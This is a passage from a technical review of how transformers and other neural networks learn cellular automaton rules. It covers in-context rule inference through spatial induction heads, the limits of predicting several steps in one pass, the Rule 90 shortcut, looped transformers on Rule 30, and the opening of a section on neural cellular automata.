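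The layer ablations are causal interventions, so we can learn more from them. When Gray set the first layer's contribution to zero, accuracy on the held-out pattern fell to 20.5% in one model and 13.1% in the other. Without the second layer, it fell to 0% in both. Both layers are therefore necessary, but removing half of a two-layer network would disrupt almost any mechanism. The 0% is also hard to interpret because all cells with the held-out pattern have the same correct output. A damaged network that gave the opposite output everywhere would score 0% whatever the lost layer had computed. Measuring accuracy on the visible patterns after the same ablation would help distinguish a specific loss from general damage.

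After the first layer, Gray's linear probe could partly recover the states of a cell's neighbours, but it did no better than chance on the "exclusive or" of the three cells. After the second layer, it recovered the exclusive or with 98.4% accuracy. Gray concludes that the first layer collects the neighbours' states and the second applies the rule, as in his hand-built block.

The second-layer result was almost inevitable, because the transformer computes its answer as a weighted sum of that layer's output. A linear probe of the layer should therefore find the answer in any network that gets it right. The first-layer results are more informative, because the network could have worked differently, for example by computing part of the rule before the last layer. But if a linear probe of the first layer fails, that shows only that no weighted sum of the layer's output gives the answer. If the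 layer holds all three states, it still contains everything needed to work out the answer.

Gray also found single units in the second layer whose activity closely matches the correct output. In one model, a unit's average activity was 1.00 when the correct output was 1 and 0.00 when it was 0. Switching off only that unit and checking which patterns the network then gets wrong would test the proposed mechanism more precisely than removing a whole layer.

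## How transformers infer a rule from examples

Gray trained each transformer on a single automaton, so its weights stored whatever it learned about the rule, including the held-out entry. A transformer can also work out a rule after training. The experimenter trains it on rollouts from many rules, freezes its weights, and then gives it the first few rows of a rollout from a rule held out of training. To continue the rollout correctly, the transformer has to infer the rule from those rows. Researchers call this in-context learning.

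### Where the rule comes from

A network can store a rule in its weights, read a description of it in the input, or infer it from examples in the input. Springer and Kenyon's networks stored Life's rule in their weights and could not have predicted any other automaton. A network that receives the rule table along with the grid only has to learn to apply a table. *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (Burtsev, 2024) compares this task with inferring the rule from a rollout. Inference is harder because the network has to find the rule before it can apply it.

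The transformer LifeGPT stores the rule of Life in its weights. Berkovich and Buehler (2024) trained it on 10,000 random 32 by 32 boards, each paired with its successor under Life. After about 20 passes through the data, it predicted at least 99.9% of cells correctly. When they fed its predictions back in as new boards, seven of ten test games stayed exactly right. In the other three, one or two wrong cells made the predictions diverge increasingly from the true game.

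An earlier version of the model, trained only on boards with about half their cells alive and without a masking technique used to train the final version, did much worse on sparse boards. Its accuracy fell below 80% on some boards with 10% to 30% of cells alive. Berkovich and Buehler suggest that births were too uncommon in its training data, but on half-full boards about 11% of cells are births, and all 512 neighbourhood patterns are equally common. This version got more than 99.5% of cells right on such boards, so if its predictions had depended only on the neighbourhood, it could have been wrong on at most two or three patterns. Errors on so few patterns could not explain its results on sparse boards unless one of them was the empty neighbourhood, and it did well on nearly empty boards, where that pattern is the most common. Its predictions must have depended on something outside the neighbourhood,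 so it had not learned Life as a local rule.

Aach, Goebbert and Jitsev had already tested inference from examples with a convolutional network in *Generalization over different cellular automata rules* (2021). They trained it to predict the next board from a few consecutive ones (the paper gives both three and four as the number). The training data came from 300 random rules similar to Life, with neighbourhoods of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 cells. The network got 92.2% of cells right on new rollouts from the training rules and 77.7% on 30 unseen rules, where the baseline was about 51%. On unseen rules with a 9 by 9 neighbourhood, it got 70.5%.

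The drop of almost 15 percentage points between familiar and unseen rules suggests that the network had partly memorised its training rules. It was most accurate on rules under which most cells keep their state or most cells switch to the opposite one, so that copying or inverting the last board gets most cells right.

### Induction heads

The best understood mechanism for in-context learning is the induction head, which researchers described in language models in 2021 and 2022. If a sequence begins A B C A, an induction head predicts B, because B followed A the last time. This takes two attention layers:

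1. **Layer 1 labels each token with the token before it.** The token B now also carries the information that it came after A.
2. **Layer 2 matches and copies.** The second A gives most of its attention to tokens labelled as coming after A, and retrieves B.

The process is the same for any A and B, so it works on sequences that never occurred in training. If the next token depends on the last three tokens instead of one, layer 1 has to label each token with the three directly before it. Those three are always in the same positions relative to the token.

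A transformer can continue a rollout in much the same way, with the neighbourhood pattern in place of A and the state it produces in place of B. If the pattern 101 produced a 1 earlier in the rollout, it will produce a 1 again. But this is difficult because the cells of a neighbourhood are not next to each other in the token sequence.

### What flattening does to a neighbourhood

Kazemian and colleagues write out each board row by row, with a separator token after every row, so a 6 by 6 board has seven tokens per row and 42 in total. Their two-dimensional rules use the von Neumann neighbourhood, which is a cell and the four cells above, below, left and right of it. In the previous board, the cell to be predicted is 42 tokens back, its left and right neighbours are 43 and 41 tokens back, and the cells above and below it are 49 and 35 tokens back.

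These distances change at the edges because the board wraps around. The left neighbour of a cell in the first column is the last cell in the same row, which is 37 tokens back instead of 43.

Some transformers score tokens by their distance alone. Kazemian and colleagues prove that no fixed score of this kind can pick out the needed cells in a single layer. On a ring of 16 cells, where each row takes up 17 tokens, one token near the start of a row needs a cell 2 tokens back, and the token 31 back is irrelevant, while for another token near the end of a row the reverse is true. A fixed score can't rank distance 2 both above and below distance 31.

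They therefore gave their transformers learned absolute positions, in which each place in the sequence has its own adjustable vector. These vectors initially contain no information about which places are neighbours, so the transformers have to learn this during training.

The proof does not cover rotary positions, the method most language models use, but rotary positions can have the same problem. Guo and Liu trained a small two-layer transformer on Life with rotary positions along the flattened sequence. It completed only 39.1% of rollouts without a mistake, and 95% of its errors were in the 28 cells on the border of the 8 by 8 board. When they encoded row and column separately, with the same number of parameters, the model completed every rollout without a mistake.

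### Gathering the cells

Kazemian and colleagues call their version of the mechanism a spatial induction head. Its first layer gathers the neighbourhood, and its second finds earlier cells with the same neighbourhood.

The first layer has to gather more than one neighbourhood because a transformer always predicts the next token. The token for one cell predicts the cell to its right, so it needs the neighbourhood of that cell. The same token also serves as an example for later predictions. It holds a state, and the second layer can use that state only if the token also holds the pattern that produced it, which is the neighbourhood of its own cell. The two neighbourhoods overlap:

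| Neighbourhood | Cells | Cells in the overlap | Cells to gather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Von Neumann | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Moore (3 by 3) | 9 | 6 | 12 |

For an elementary rule, a cell's neighbourhood covers positions −1, 0 and 1, and its right-hand neighbour's covers 0, 1 and 2, so together they cover four positions. On a board, the 3 by 3 blocks around two side-by-side cells share two columns, so together they cover three rows and four columns. All of these cells are in the previous row or board.

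Kazemian and colleagues prove that both designs described earlier, one with an attention head per cell and the other with a single shared head, can do this. The first design uses four heads for elementary rules and eight for von Neumann rules.

The shared head works by labelling cells. On a ring of 16 cells, the labels can repeat 1, 2, 3, 4, so that any four neighbouring cells have different labels. The head gives a cell twice as much attention in state 1 as in state 0, and it returns the total attention for each label. The feedforward network can tell which state the cell was in by comparing each total with the attention on a fixed reference token. The 6 by 6 board uses 12 labels. In both designs, the number of values needed to encode a position doesn't grow with the size of the board or the length of the rollout.

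### Matching and counting

The Rule 110 rollout worked out earlier shows what the second layer does. Its first three rows were:

| Row | States |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 |
| 3 | 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 1 |

Suppose a transformer receives the first two rows and has to predict the third. The first cell has the pattern 011 in row 2. The same pattern occurred around the second cell in row 1 and produced a 1, so the transformer predicts 1. The second cell has the pattern 111, which did not occur in row 1, so the transformer can only guess. Once the correct state, 0, is in the input, it becomes an example. The third cell also has the pattern 111, so the transformer can now predict 0.

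For a deterministic rule, a single match settles the answer. Kazemian and colleagues also study stochastic rules, under which each pattern leads to each state with some fixed probability. Here the transformer has to estimate the probability from all the matches. If pattern c has occurred n_c times and state y followed it n_cy times, the best estimate is

(n_cy + a) / (n_c + V a)

where V is the number of states and a describes how the experimenter draws the rules. With a = 1, all possible probabilities are equally likely in advance. Suppose there are two states, and a pattern has led to a 1 in four of five cases. The estimated probability of a 1 is then (4 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 5/7, or about 71%. This is lower than the observed 80% because five cases are weak evidence. With no cases at all, the estimate is 1/2, and with thousands it is almost the same as the observed frequency. As a approaches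 0, the formula becomes the observed frequency, which for a deterministic rule is the right answer after one case.

This is the Bayes predictor for the task. When rules are drawn this way, no other predictor has a lower expected log loss, a penalty that grows as a model assigns less probability to the actual outcome.

An attention head can compute the formula because attention is a weighted average. In the example, the five matching cells each get a weight of 1. An extra token gets a weight of V a = 2 and counts as half a 0 and half a 1. The weighted average is (4 + 2 × ½) / (5 + 2), which is 5/7 again.

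Sharper attention reduces the influence of cells that don't match. This is enough for a deterministic rule, because all the matches agree. A stochastic rule also requires the matches to have nearly equal weights. If the first layer's gathering is slightly inaccurate, sharper attention exaggerates small differences between matches, so some examples count for more. Kazemian and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can still come as close to the Bayes predictor as desired, provided the gathering is accurate enough. For deterministic rules, the transformer can be exactly right whenever the pattern has occurred before.

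The second layer also has to exclude the starting row, whose states did not come from the rule. Kazemian and colleagues illustrate this with a ring of eight 1s under a rule that turns every cell to 0. The starting cells have no previous row, so the first layer gathers 1s from the starting row itself, and each of the eight cells looks like a case in which 111 produced a 1. After the first 0 in the next row, there are eight false examples and one true one, so the head would give 1, the wrong answer, a probability of 8/9. In the proof, a term in the attention score excludes the starting row.

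Whether gradient descent finds such weights, and whether a successful network works this way, are questions for experiments.

### Results on held-out rules

Kazemian and colleagues trained two-layer transformers of both designs in three settings, with 50 million training rollouts in each. The deterministic experiments were as follows:

| | Two-state ring | Three-state ring | Two-dimensional board |
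|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 16 cells | 32 cells | 6 by 6 |
| Neighbourhood patterns | 8 | 27 | 32 |
| Training rules | 203 | 3,621,300 | 315,859 |
| Test rules | 25 | 122,640 | 10,904 |
| Steps in the input | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Steps to predict | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Cells right in a free rollout | 99.99% to 100% | 100% | 99.99% to 100% |
| Sequences with no mistakes, given the true history | 99.90% to 99.94% | 99.89% to 99.94% | 99.89% to 100% |

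In a free rollout, the transformer uses its own earlier predictions as input. In the last row of the table, it receives the correct states up to each cell, so one mistake can't cause another. The ranges cover both designs.

Swapping left and right or 0 and 1 turns some elementary rules into others. Kazemian and colleagues kept each such family together in either the training set or the test set, so no test rule was a mirrored or swapped version of a training rule. For the two-state ring, 203 training rules were enough, whereas Aach and colleagues' network did poorly on unseen rules after training on 300. But elementary rules have only eight lines, and the 203 make up most of the 256 that exist.

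Even a perfect predictor will often be wrong about individual cells under a stochastic rule, so the right comparison is with the counting formula. On the two-state ring, the transformers' most likely state was correct 74.7% to 74.9% of the time when they had the true history, compared with 75.0% for the formula.

A more sensitive measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra log loss from using the transformer's probabilities instead of the formula's. In free rollouts, it was between 0.0004 and 0.0044 nats in all six cases. For a cell where the formula gives a probability of 5/7, a divergence of 0.005 nats corresponds to an error of four or five percentage points.

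The distance from the rule that generated the data was larger, at 0.0185 to 0.0881 nats. Most of this was unavoidable, because the formula itself has only a limited number of cases from which to estimate each probability. Subtracting the distance between each transformer and the formula leaves the formula's own error, which is almost exactly the same for both designs. It is 0.0165 nats on the two-state ring, 0.0286 on the two-dimensional board and 0.0855 on the three-state ring. The error is largest on the three-state ring because the transformer has to estimate probabilities for three states after each of 27 patterns.

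The results are strong, but the tests were favourable. Every test input contained all the neighbourhood patterns, so the transformers never had to deal with a missing pattern. Kazemian and colleagues report only one network for each design and setting, so their results don't show how often training succeeds. They also chose the number of attention heads to match the theory.

They worked out the Moore neighbourhood on paper but did not train on it. An arbitrary rule for this neighbourhood has 512 lines, and if all patterns were equally common, seeing every line would take about 3,500 cells on average. On a 6 by 6 board, that is about 97 steps, or more than 4,000 tokens. Their longest two-dimensional inputs had ten steps.

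### Evidence that the trained networks gather and match

Kazemian and colleagues first checked where the attention went in 20,000 test rollouts. In both designs, a substantial share of the first layer's attention went to the cells it should gather according to the theory, and a substantial share of the second layer's went to earlier cells with a matching neighbourhood.

They then removed attention to those cells. Accuracy fell in all three settings, whether they blocked the cells to be gathered in layer 1 or the matching cells in layer 2. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen cells had little effect. This is a causal intervention, so it is better evidence than the attention patterns alone. But the control doesn't match the attention the blocked cells received, and blocking cells that receive little attention should have little effect anyway.

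The probes provide a more specific test because the neighbourhood should become readable at different points in the two designs. With one head per cell, a linear probe should be able to read it immediately after the first layer's attention. With a shared head, the states are still mixed together at that point, so the probe should succeed only after the feedforward network has separated them. Kazemian and colleagues found this difference in all three settings. As predicted, the probabilities from the counting formula also became readable after the second layer's attention in both designs. A general tendency for information to become easier to read in later layers would not explain why the two designs differ.

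The first layer is supposed to gather both the neighbourhood of the cell to be predicted and the pattern that produced the token's own state. The probe tested only for the neighbourhood. There is indirect evidence for the pattern, since the second layer could hardly single out matching cells if their tokens carried no trace of that pattern.

In the spatial induction head, the token for the outcome stores the pattern that came before it, but a transformer could do the same job by storing the outcome with the earlier pattern. Guo and Liu found networks of both kinds. One of their designs had to learn the pairing itself, and it stored the pairing with the outcome in all three training runs. Another design could combine each board with the ones before and after it, and its attention went mostly to the earlier pattern. They caution that attention patterns like these don't identify a unique mechanism.

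### Transformers that often fail to infer the rule

Guo and Liu's own results are much less encouraging. They trained on half of the 262,144 rules based on a cell's state and neighbour count, and tested on the other half. The input was eight boards, and a rollout counted as correct only if all eight predicted boards were. They trained each transformer three times:

| Transformer | Average share of correct rollouts on unseen rules | Separate runs |
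|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 25.8% | 17.8%, 28.6%, 31.2% |
| 4 layers | 85.6% | 92.6%, 76.4%, 87.8% |
| 6 layers | 37.3% | 49.0%, 4.1%, 58.9% |
| 8 layers | 52.7% | 4.1%, 84.7%, 69.2% |
| LifeGPT's design, 4 layers | 64.2% | 94.9%, 50.9%, 46.8% |
| 2 layers, with each cell's previous neighbourhood added | 99.9% | 99.8%, 99.9%, 99.9% |

The larger transformers were also wider. The two runs that scored 4.1% never learned to use the input's evidence about the rule, since a predictor that ignores this evidence gets the same score. More training sometimes helped. A six-layer run with five times as many updates reached 88%, but two of three eight-layer runs with that many updates still ignored the evidence.

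The transformers that did learn inferred rules rather than recalling them. The four-layer design completed 86.7% of rollouts for training rules and 85.6% for unseen ones, a far smaller difference than Aach and colleagues found. Memorising 131,072 training rules individually would have been much harder than memorising 300.

These results don't contradict those of Kazemian and colleagues, because the experiments differed in scale. Guo and Liu's two-layer transformer used 64 numbers per token and trained on about 20 million rollouts. Kazemian and colleagues' networks for two-dimensional deterministic automata used 1,024 numbers per token and made five passes through 50 million rollouts. Those automata also had smaller neighbourhoods, with five cells instead of nine. Researchers would need to vary these differences one at a time to tell which matters most.

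The last row of the table suggests that the difficulty lies in assembling the patterns to be matched. Guo and Liu added to each token the 3 by 3 neighbourhood that its cell had on the previous board, which is the pattern that produced the cell's current state. This supplied much of what the first layer would otherwise have to compute, and it raised the two-layer transformer from 25.8% to 99.9% with only 704 extra parameters. Matching was apparently easy to learn once the patterns were in place. The transformer still needed position information, without which it completed only about 8% of rollouts, even with the neighbourhoods added.

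Matching can also fail when examples are scarce. Another of Guo and Liu's designs received each cell's neighbourhood but had to learn to pair it with the outcome on the next board, and it completed 88.8% of rollouts. Its first-step errors were concentrated on combinations of state and neighbour count that had appeared only once or twice. It was wrong 7% to 23% of the time, depending on the run, on combinations that had appeared once, and made no errors on those that had appeared at least 17 times.

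The way attention is divided among examples helps explain this pattern. Eight boards of 64 cells provide 448 examples. If a matching example gets 100 times as much attention as any other, a single match still receives only 18% of the total, and the rest goes to examples of other combinations. Seventeen matches would together receive 80%. Kazemian and colleagues' theorem reflects the same problem, since it requires a larger advantage for a match when matches are rarer. But fixing the attention at a sharper setting did not repair Guo and Liu's network, so overly spread-out attention can't be the whole explanation.

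### When the input doesn't contain the answer

A spatial induction head has nothing to average if the pattern has not occurred before. Guo and Liu tested the exception Gilpin allowed for, in which a network can instead use what it has learned about a whole type of automaton.

In one experiment, the rules always gave opposite next states to a live cell and a dead cell, each with three live neighbours, and did the same for cells with four. If the input shows a dead cell with three live neighbours becoming live, the transformer can infer that a live cell with three will die, even if no such cell has appeared. About 10% of the training rollouts and all of the test rollouts required this inference.

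Two small transformers that retrieved examples only once completed 42.2% and 71.5% of rollouts on this test, although both had been perfect on unseen rules when the input contained the answer. With four rounds of retrieval, both reached 99.5%, but one also needed a training loss that gave extra weight to the cells in question. The extra rounds also added parameters, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rounds or the parameters caused the improvement. The ordinary four-layer transformer completed 78.6% of rollouts, and 97.2% with the previous neighbourhoods added.

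## Predicting several steps ahead

A network can predict the row four steps ahead in two ways. It can predict the next row, take that row as its new input, and repeat this three more times. Or it can output the fourth row directly, in a single pass through its layers. If training scores only the fourth row, any method that predicts it correctly scores equally well.

Predicting one step at a time requires only the one-step rule, but a wrong cell in one row can cause errors in later rows. If a network instead jumps several steps at once, each predicted cell depends on a wider stretch of the input. With a five-cell neighbourhood, that stretch is 9 cells for two steps and 17 for four, and 17 cells can form 131,072 patterns. The convolutional networks that Springer and Kenyon trained on several steps of Life had to jump, but they had only one rule to learn. A transformer that jumps under an unfamiliar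 rule also has to work out the rule from its input.

### Burtsev's experiment

Burtsev tested this on rings of 20 cells with five-cell neighbourhoods. Such a neighbourhood has 32 possible patterns, which allows about 4.3 billion rules. He generated 950,000 rollouts for training and 100,000 for testing, each with a random rule and a random starting row, and kept the test rules out of training. His transformer had four layers with eight attention heads each, and represented each token with 512 numbers. It received ten rows, followed by blank tokens in place of whatever it had to predict.

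To check that ten rows were enough, Burtsev estimated how long it takes for all 32 patterns to appear. If they are equally common, seeing each at least once takes 32 × (ln 32 + 0.577) ≈ 129 cells on average, or about 6.5 steps at 20 cells per row. The transformer's accuracy stopped improving after eight steps, close to the estimate.

However, some patterns are often more common than others. *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a follow-up to Burtsev's study, includes a sample rollout from the same kind of data. In that rollout, the ring soon alternates between two rows that contain only 10 of the 32 patterns.

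Burtsev compared four training tasks, and measured the share of cells that the transformer got right:

| Training task | Next row | One row skipped | Two or three rows skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a single row | 0.96 | 0.80 | Below 0.75 |
| Predict the next four rows together | Above 0.96 | 0.95 | About 0.75 |
| Predict a row and state the rule | Above 0.96 | 0.91 | About 0.85 |
| Predict a row when given the rule | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 | About 0.75 |

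Random guessing would score 0.5, and with independent errors, a score of 0.80 would make only about 1% of rows perfect.

Training on the intermediate rows helped most when the transformer skipped one row, and training it to state the rule helped most with longer jumps. Burtsev suggests that an internal representation of the rule is harder to learn but more useful over several steps. The last line of the table complicates this explanation, because having the rule available was evidently not enough for a longer jump. Transformers that received the rule as input were almost perfect up to two steps ahead, but then fell to about 0.75, below those that had to work out the rule and state it.

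All four versions did better when they produced the same rows one at a time. They could apply a rule but had trouble applying it several times within one pass.

Burtsev considered whether the transformer failed because it had nowhere to store the intermediate rows or because it had too few layers to compute them in sequence. Transformers that predict four rows together have separate tokens for each intermediate row, but they also failed on longer jumps, so a lack of storage could not explain their failure. When he varied the number of layers in these transformers, accurate prediction took 2 layers for one step, 4 for two steps, 7 for three and 10 for four.

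Those layer counts are close to what the mechanism described by Kazemian and colleagues would require. It uses one layer to gather a neighbourhood and another to find matching examples, so repeating it for one, two, three and four steps would take 2, 4, 6 and 8 layers. But the layer counts alone can't show that Burtsev's transformers worked this way.

### How far extra computation helps

*Beyond Memorization* tests four-layer transformers that use 128 numbers per token on the same task. It uses a stricter score, the share of test cases in which all 20 cells are right. That share was 95% for the next row, 40% for two steps ahead, and under 25% for three or four.

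Training these transformers on the rule did not improve their predictions over longer jumps, which conflicts with Burtsev's earlier result. The stricter score may partly explain the difference, because if errors were independent, raising per-cell accuracy from 0.75 to 0.85 would raise the share of perfect rows only from 0.3% to 4%. Supplying the rule again helped with the next row but not with jumps of two or more steps.

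As layers were added, accuracy for one and two steps levelled off at four to six layers, while accuracy for three steps kept improving up to about 12. Four-step prediction stayed poor even with 16 layers, whereas Burtsev had needed only ten to predict four steps well. He had trained his deeper transformers on all the intermediate rows and scored each cell separately, and either difference could explain the gap. Widening the transformers beyond 128 numbers per token had little effect.

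The study then kept four layers and tried other ways to add computation:

| Method | Furthest reliable prediction | Training on intermediate rows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 1 step | No |
| Transformer with recurrent memory | 2 steps | No |
| Transformer with adaptive computation time | 2 steps | No |
| Reinforcement learning, with extra tokens before the answer | 3 steps | No |
| Writing out each row before the answer | 4 steps, the most tested | Yes |

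The transformer with recurrent memory reads the input two rows at a time and passes a memory from each pair to the next. Adaptive computation time lets a network vary how much computation it does before giving an output. Graves (2016) introduced it for an older type of network in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*. Here, each layer could run up to four times. After each run, a small extra unit output a number, and the repetition stopped when these numbers added up to almost 1.

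Much of the benefit may come simply from repeating layers, since running each layer exactly three times also improved the ordinary transformer's predictions two and three steps ahead. Adaptive repetition did better when the transformer had to predict all the rows together.

In reinforcement learning, the transformer generated extra tokens before its answer and received a reward for the share of cells it got right in the final row. The reward did not depend on the extra tokens, so they did not have to match the true intermediate rows. The transformer did best when it wrote out each row, predicting more than 90% of final rows perfectly up to four steps ahead. But this avoids the limit on predicting several steps at once by returning to predicting one step at a time.

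Large language models can also write out intermediate steps. One version of the task describes friends who raise their hands in rounds. With seven friends, each affected only by the two beside them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 72% for predicting the next round and 69% for four rounds ahead. Another model extracted the answers with about 80% accuracy, so even perfect answers would have scored only about 80%. With 20 friends and five-person neighbourhoods, no model scored above 10%. All the models tested are now more than a year old, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones.

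For a single fixed rule, a network that repeats the same layers can predict much further ahead. In *LSTM-UT*, Kavuncu and Hafez (2026) trained looped transformers, which apply one block of layers repeatedly, on Rule 30 with rings of 64 cells. Each pass through the block corresponded to one step of the automaton. They trained on 1 to 12 steps and scored only the final row. The plain version learned these lengths but broke down between steps 18 and 31, depending on the run.

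The main problem was that small numerical errors persisted from pass to pass. In the plain version, each pass adds an update to the numbers it receives, so old errors carry over unless the update corrects them. Kavuncu and Hafez's only change was to multiply the old numbers by 0.9 before adding the update. An error that the update doesn't affect then shrinks by 10% per pass and halves in six or seven passes. All five runs with this change were accurate at step 60, with an average of 99.6% of rows perfect.

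They found the same for five other designs in which old information fades. All 30 runs of the six designs reached step 60, and 29 still got more than half the rows exactly right at step 1,000. Fading wasn't always enough, though. A seventh design, which combined it with a gate on the updates, succeeded in only two of five runs.

Looping therefore removes the depth limit for Rule 30, because the number of passes can grow with the number of steps. However, these networks stored one rule in their weights and did not have to infer it. They also trained on both single steps and longer rollouts, and the single steps provided direct evidence of what one pass should do.

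### The Rule 90 shortcut

A jump doesn't always require the work of simulating every step. Under Rule 90, a cell's next state is the exclusive or (XOR) of its left and right neighbours, which is 1 when they differ. Write x(i) for the starting state of cell i and ⊕ for XOR. After one step, the left neighbour of cell i contains x(i−2) ⊕ x(i), and the right neighbour contains x(i) ⊕ x(i+2). After two steps, cell i therefore contains

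x(i−2) ⊕ x(i) ⊕ x(i) ⊕ x(i+2) = x(i−2) ⊕ x(i+2)

because the XOR of any value with itself is 0. Two steps of Rule 90 do the same as one step with neighbours twice as far away. The same cancellation turns two of these double steps into a single step with neighbours four cells away, and so on. After 2^k steps, a cell is the XOR of the two starting cells that were 2^k places to its left and right.

A ring of 12 cells shows this for four steps:

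| Step | States |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 |
| 2 | 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 1 1 |
| 3 | 0 1 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 1 1 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 |

The sixth cell is 1 after four steps. The shortcut gives the same answer from the second and tenth cells of the starting row, which are 1 and 0. On a large enough ring, a cell's state after 1,024 steps also depends on just two starting cells, and one layer of attention could collect both.

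Other numbers of steps take a few jumps. For example, 13 = 8 + 4 + 1, so 13 steps are the same as a jump of eight, a jump of four and a single step. Rule 150 has a similar shortcut, but its XOR also includes the centre cell.

Training can find shortcuts of this general kind. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied semiautomata, machines with a few possible states that read one symbol per step. One adds up the numbers it reads and keeps only the remainder after division by 7. Transformers failed when they had to learn the final state directly, but succeeded when they wrote out every intermediate state. Tsilivis and colleagues then removed the intermediate states from the training data a few at a time. The resulting transformers could often jump 15 to 25 steps with only four layers.

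Width helped these transformers more than depth, the opposite of the finding in *Beyond Memorization*, perhaps because the tasks differ. A wide layer can add many numbers at once, and the network can take the remainder at the end. Even for a semiautomaton without such a simple rule, a network can combine the effects of two steps into one small table, then combine those tables in pairs, which covers 25 steps in five rounds. For a cellular automaton, the state is the whole row, and a ring of 20 cells has more than a million possible rows, so complete tables of this kind would be impractically large.

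### Rules with no known shortcut

Nobody has found a general shortcut for Rule 30 like the one for Rule 90. Rule 30 computes x(i−1) ⊕ (x(i) or x(i+1)), and the "or" prevents the terms from cancelling as they do in Rule 90.

Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offers a $10,000 prize for settling whether any method can find the nth cell of Rule 30's center column with less than about n units of work. This is the column directly below the starting cell when Rule 30 starts from a single 1. Finding the nth cell by running the rule takes about n² cell updates, so a method that needed more than n units of work but less than n² would be useful without settling the question. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a website about the problem, lists this prize and Wolfram's two others as unclaimed in October 2026.

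Computational irreducibility is Stephen Wolfram's name for the idea that, for many systems, no method can predict the outcome with much less work than running the system itself. For Rule 30, this is a conjecture, and the failure to find a shortcut is some evidence for it. Even if the conjecture is true, there can be shortcuts for particular cells. For example, each diagonal near the right edge of the Rule 30 pattern repeats with a period that is a power of two, so a network could predict those cells from the row number alone.

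The theoretical argument for Rule 110 is stronger. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) presents predicting Rule 110 as an inherently serial problem, in which each step has to wait for the one before. Rule 110 can carry out any computation if it has a suitable starting row, and many prediction problems for cellular automata are P-complete, meaning that a fast parallel method for one of them would provide fast parallel methods for every problem an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. The argument depends on the assumption that no such method exists, which most researchers believe.

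The argument is also about the hardest starting rows and about jumps that keep getting longer, so it doesn't explain why transformers struggle with three or four steps. For one fixed rule with a five-cell neighbourhood, a wide enough network of Gilpin's templates could make a four-step jump without computing the intermediate rows. It would need at most 131,072 filters and one further layer.

*Deep tensor networks with matrix product operators* (2022) estimates how quickly that width might grow for Rule 30. In its networks, each position passes a set of values to the next, and an exact one-step network passes four. The estimate for a single layer that jumps j steps is about 4^j values, or 256 for four steps. Chaining j one-step networks without simplifying the result would give the same number, so the estimate in effect assumes there is no shortcut.

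### What a correct jump reveals

A network that predicts every possible jump of a given length correctly has learned the correct function for that length, but this doesn't establish which one-step rule it would apply. Rules 105 and 150 give opposite outputs for all eight patterns, yet they agree after two steps. After one step, each of the three cells in the middle row has the opposite state under Rule 105 from the one it has under Rule 150, which flips their XOR. Rule 105 then outputs the opposite of that XOR, which gives the same result as Rule 150. No amount of training data on two-step jumps can distinguish these rules.

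A correct answer may also require very little computation. In the sample rollout that alternates between two rows, the answers for one and three steps ahead are the same, and the network could copy them from its input. On a ring of 64 cells, Rule 90 turns every starting row into all 0s after 32 steps, because the cells 32 places to the left and right of any cell are the same cell. A network that always output 0s would be correct from then on. Experimenters should therefore compare a network's score with simple baselines, such as copying an earlier row, and report separately on rollouts that haven't started repeating.

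The number of layers can rule out some methods. A four-layer transformer that directly predicts the state 25 steps ahead can't use a separate layer for each step, so the transformers that Tsilivis and colleagues trained must have combined steps. The depth of a deep network doesn't show which method it uses, since it may have enough layers to simulate every step and still use a shortcut.

Rule 90 would allow a more direct test of whether networks simulate each step or learn to compute the result directly from the starting cells. After 15 steps, a cell depends on 16 starting cells, but after 16 steps it depends on only two. An experimenter could train two networks of the same design, one to predict 15 steps ahead and the other 16. The 16-step task should be slightly harder if the networks simulate each step, but much easier if they learn the shortcut.

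Methods that perform similarly on ordinary data can also differ when the test conditions change. When Tsilivis and colleagues changed how they generated the input symbols, the transformers that skipped the intermediate states were much less likely to stay accurate than those that wrote out each state. The plain looped transformers showed a similar weakness on longer rollouts.

Kavuncu and Hafez also altered the internal numbers of their looped transformers six passes into a rollout, by enough to make the later output wrong. The rows could no longer match the true rollout, but each new row could still follow correctly from the wrong row before it. This correct updating resumed in 52% to 94% of cases in the six designs that reliably reached step 60, compared with 8% in the plain version. A network that computed each later row directly from the starting row would not be expected to follow the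 damaged one. The recovery is therefore good evidence that these transformers apply Rule 30 to their current row at each pass, which correct final rows alone could not have shown.

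## Neural cellular automata and rules that are themselves learned

The looped transformers trained on Rule 30 had to reproduce an existing rule. A neural cellular automaton also applies one small network repeatedly, but the network itself is the rule. The experimenter chooses an outcome rather than a rule, such as a picture that the grid should grow into, and training searches for weights that produce it.

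Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues introduced this method in *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020). Their automaton grows from a single live cell into a small image, and much of the later work keeps the same basic design.

### How a neural cellular automaton works

Each cell in the 2020 model holds 16 numbers. Four give its colour and opacity, and the other 12 are hidden channels. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026) notes that the hidden channels have no predefined meaning, so they can serve as memory or as signals between cells.

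Zuo, Shi and Liu (2026), in *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?*, rebuilt the model and describe its update step in detail:

1. **Perception.** Fixed 3 by 3 filters collect information about the neighbourhood. One copies the cell's own 16 numbers, and two others measure how each number changes across the neighbourhood, horizontally and vertically. This gives 48 numbers.
2. **Update.** A network with one hidden layer of 128 units turns the 48 numbers into 16 changes, one for each channel. Every cell uses the same weights, about 8,200 in all.
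3. **Random mask.** Each cell adds its changes with a probability of one half, and otherwise keeps its old numbers.
4. **Living mask.** A cell becomes all zeros unless its 3 by 3 block contains an opacity above 0.1 both before and after the update.

Without the living mask, one step is

new state = old state + m × f(perception)

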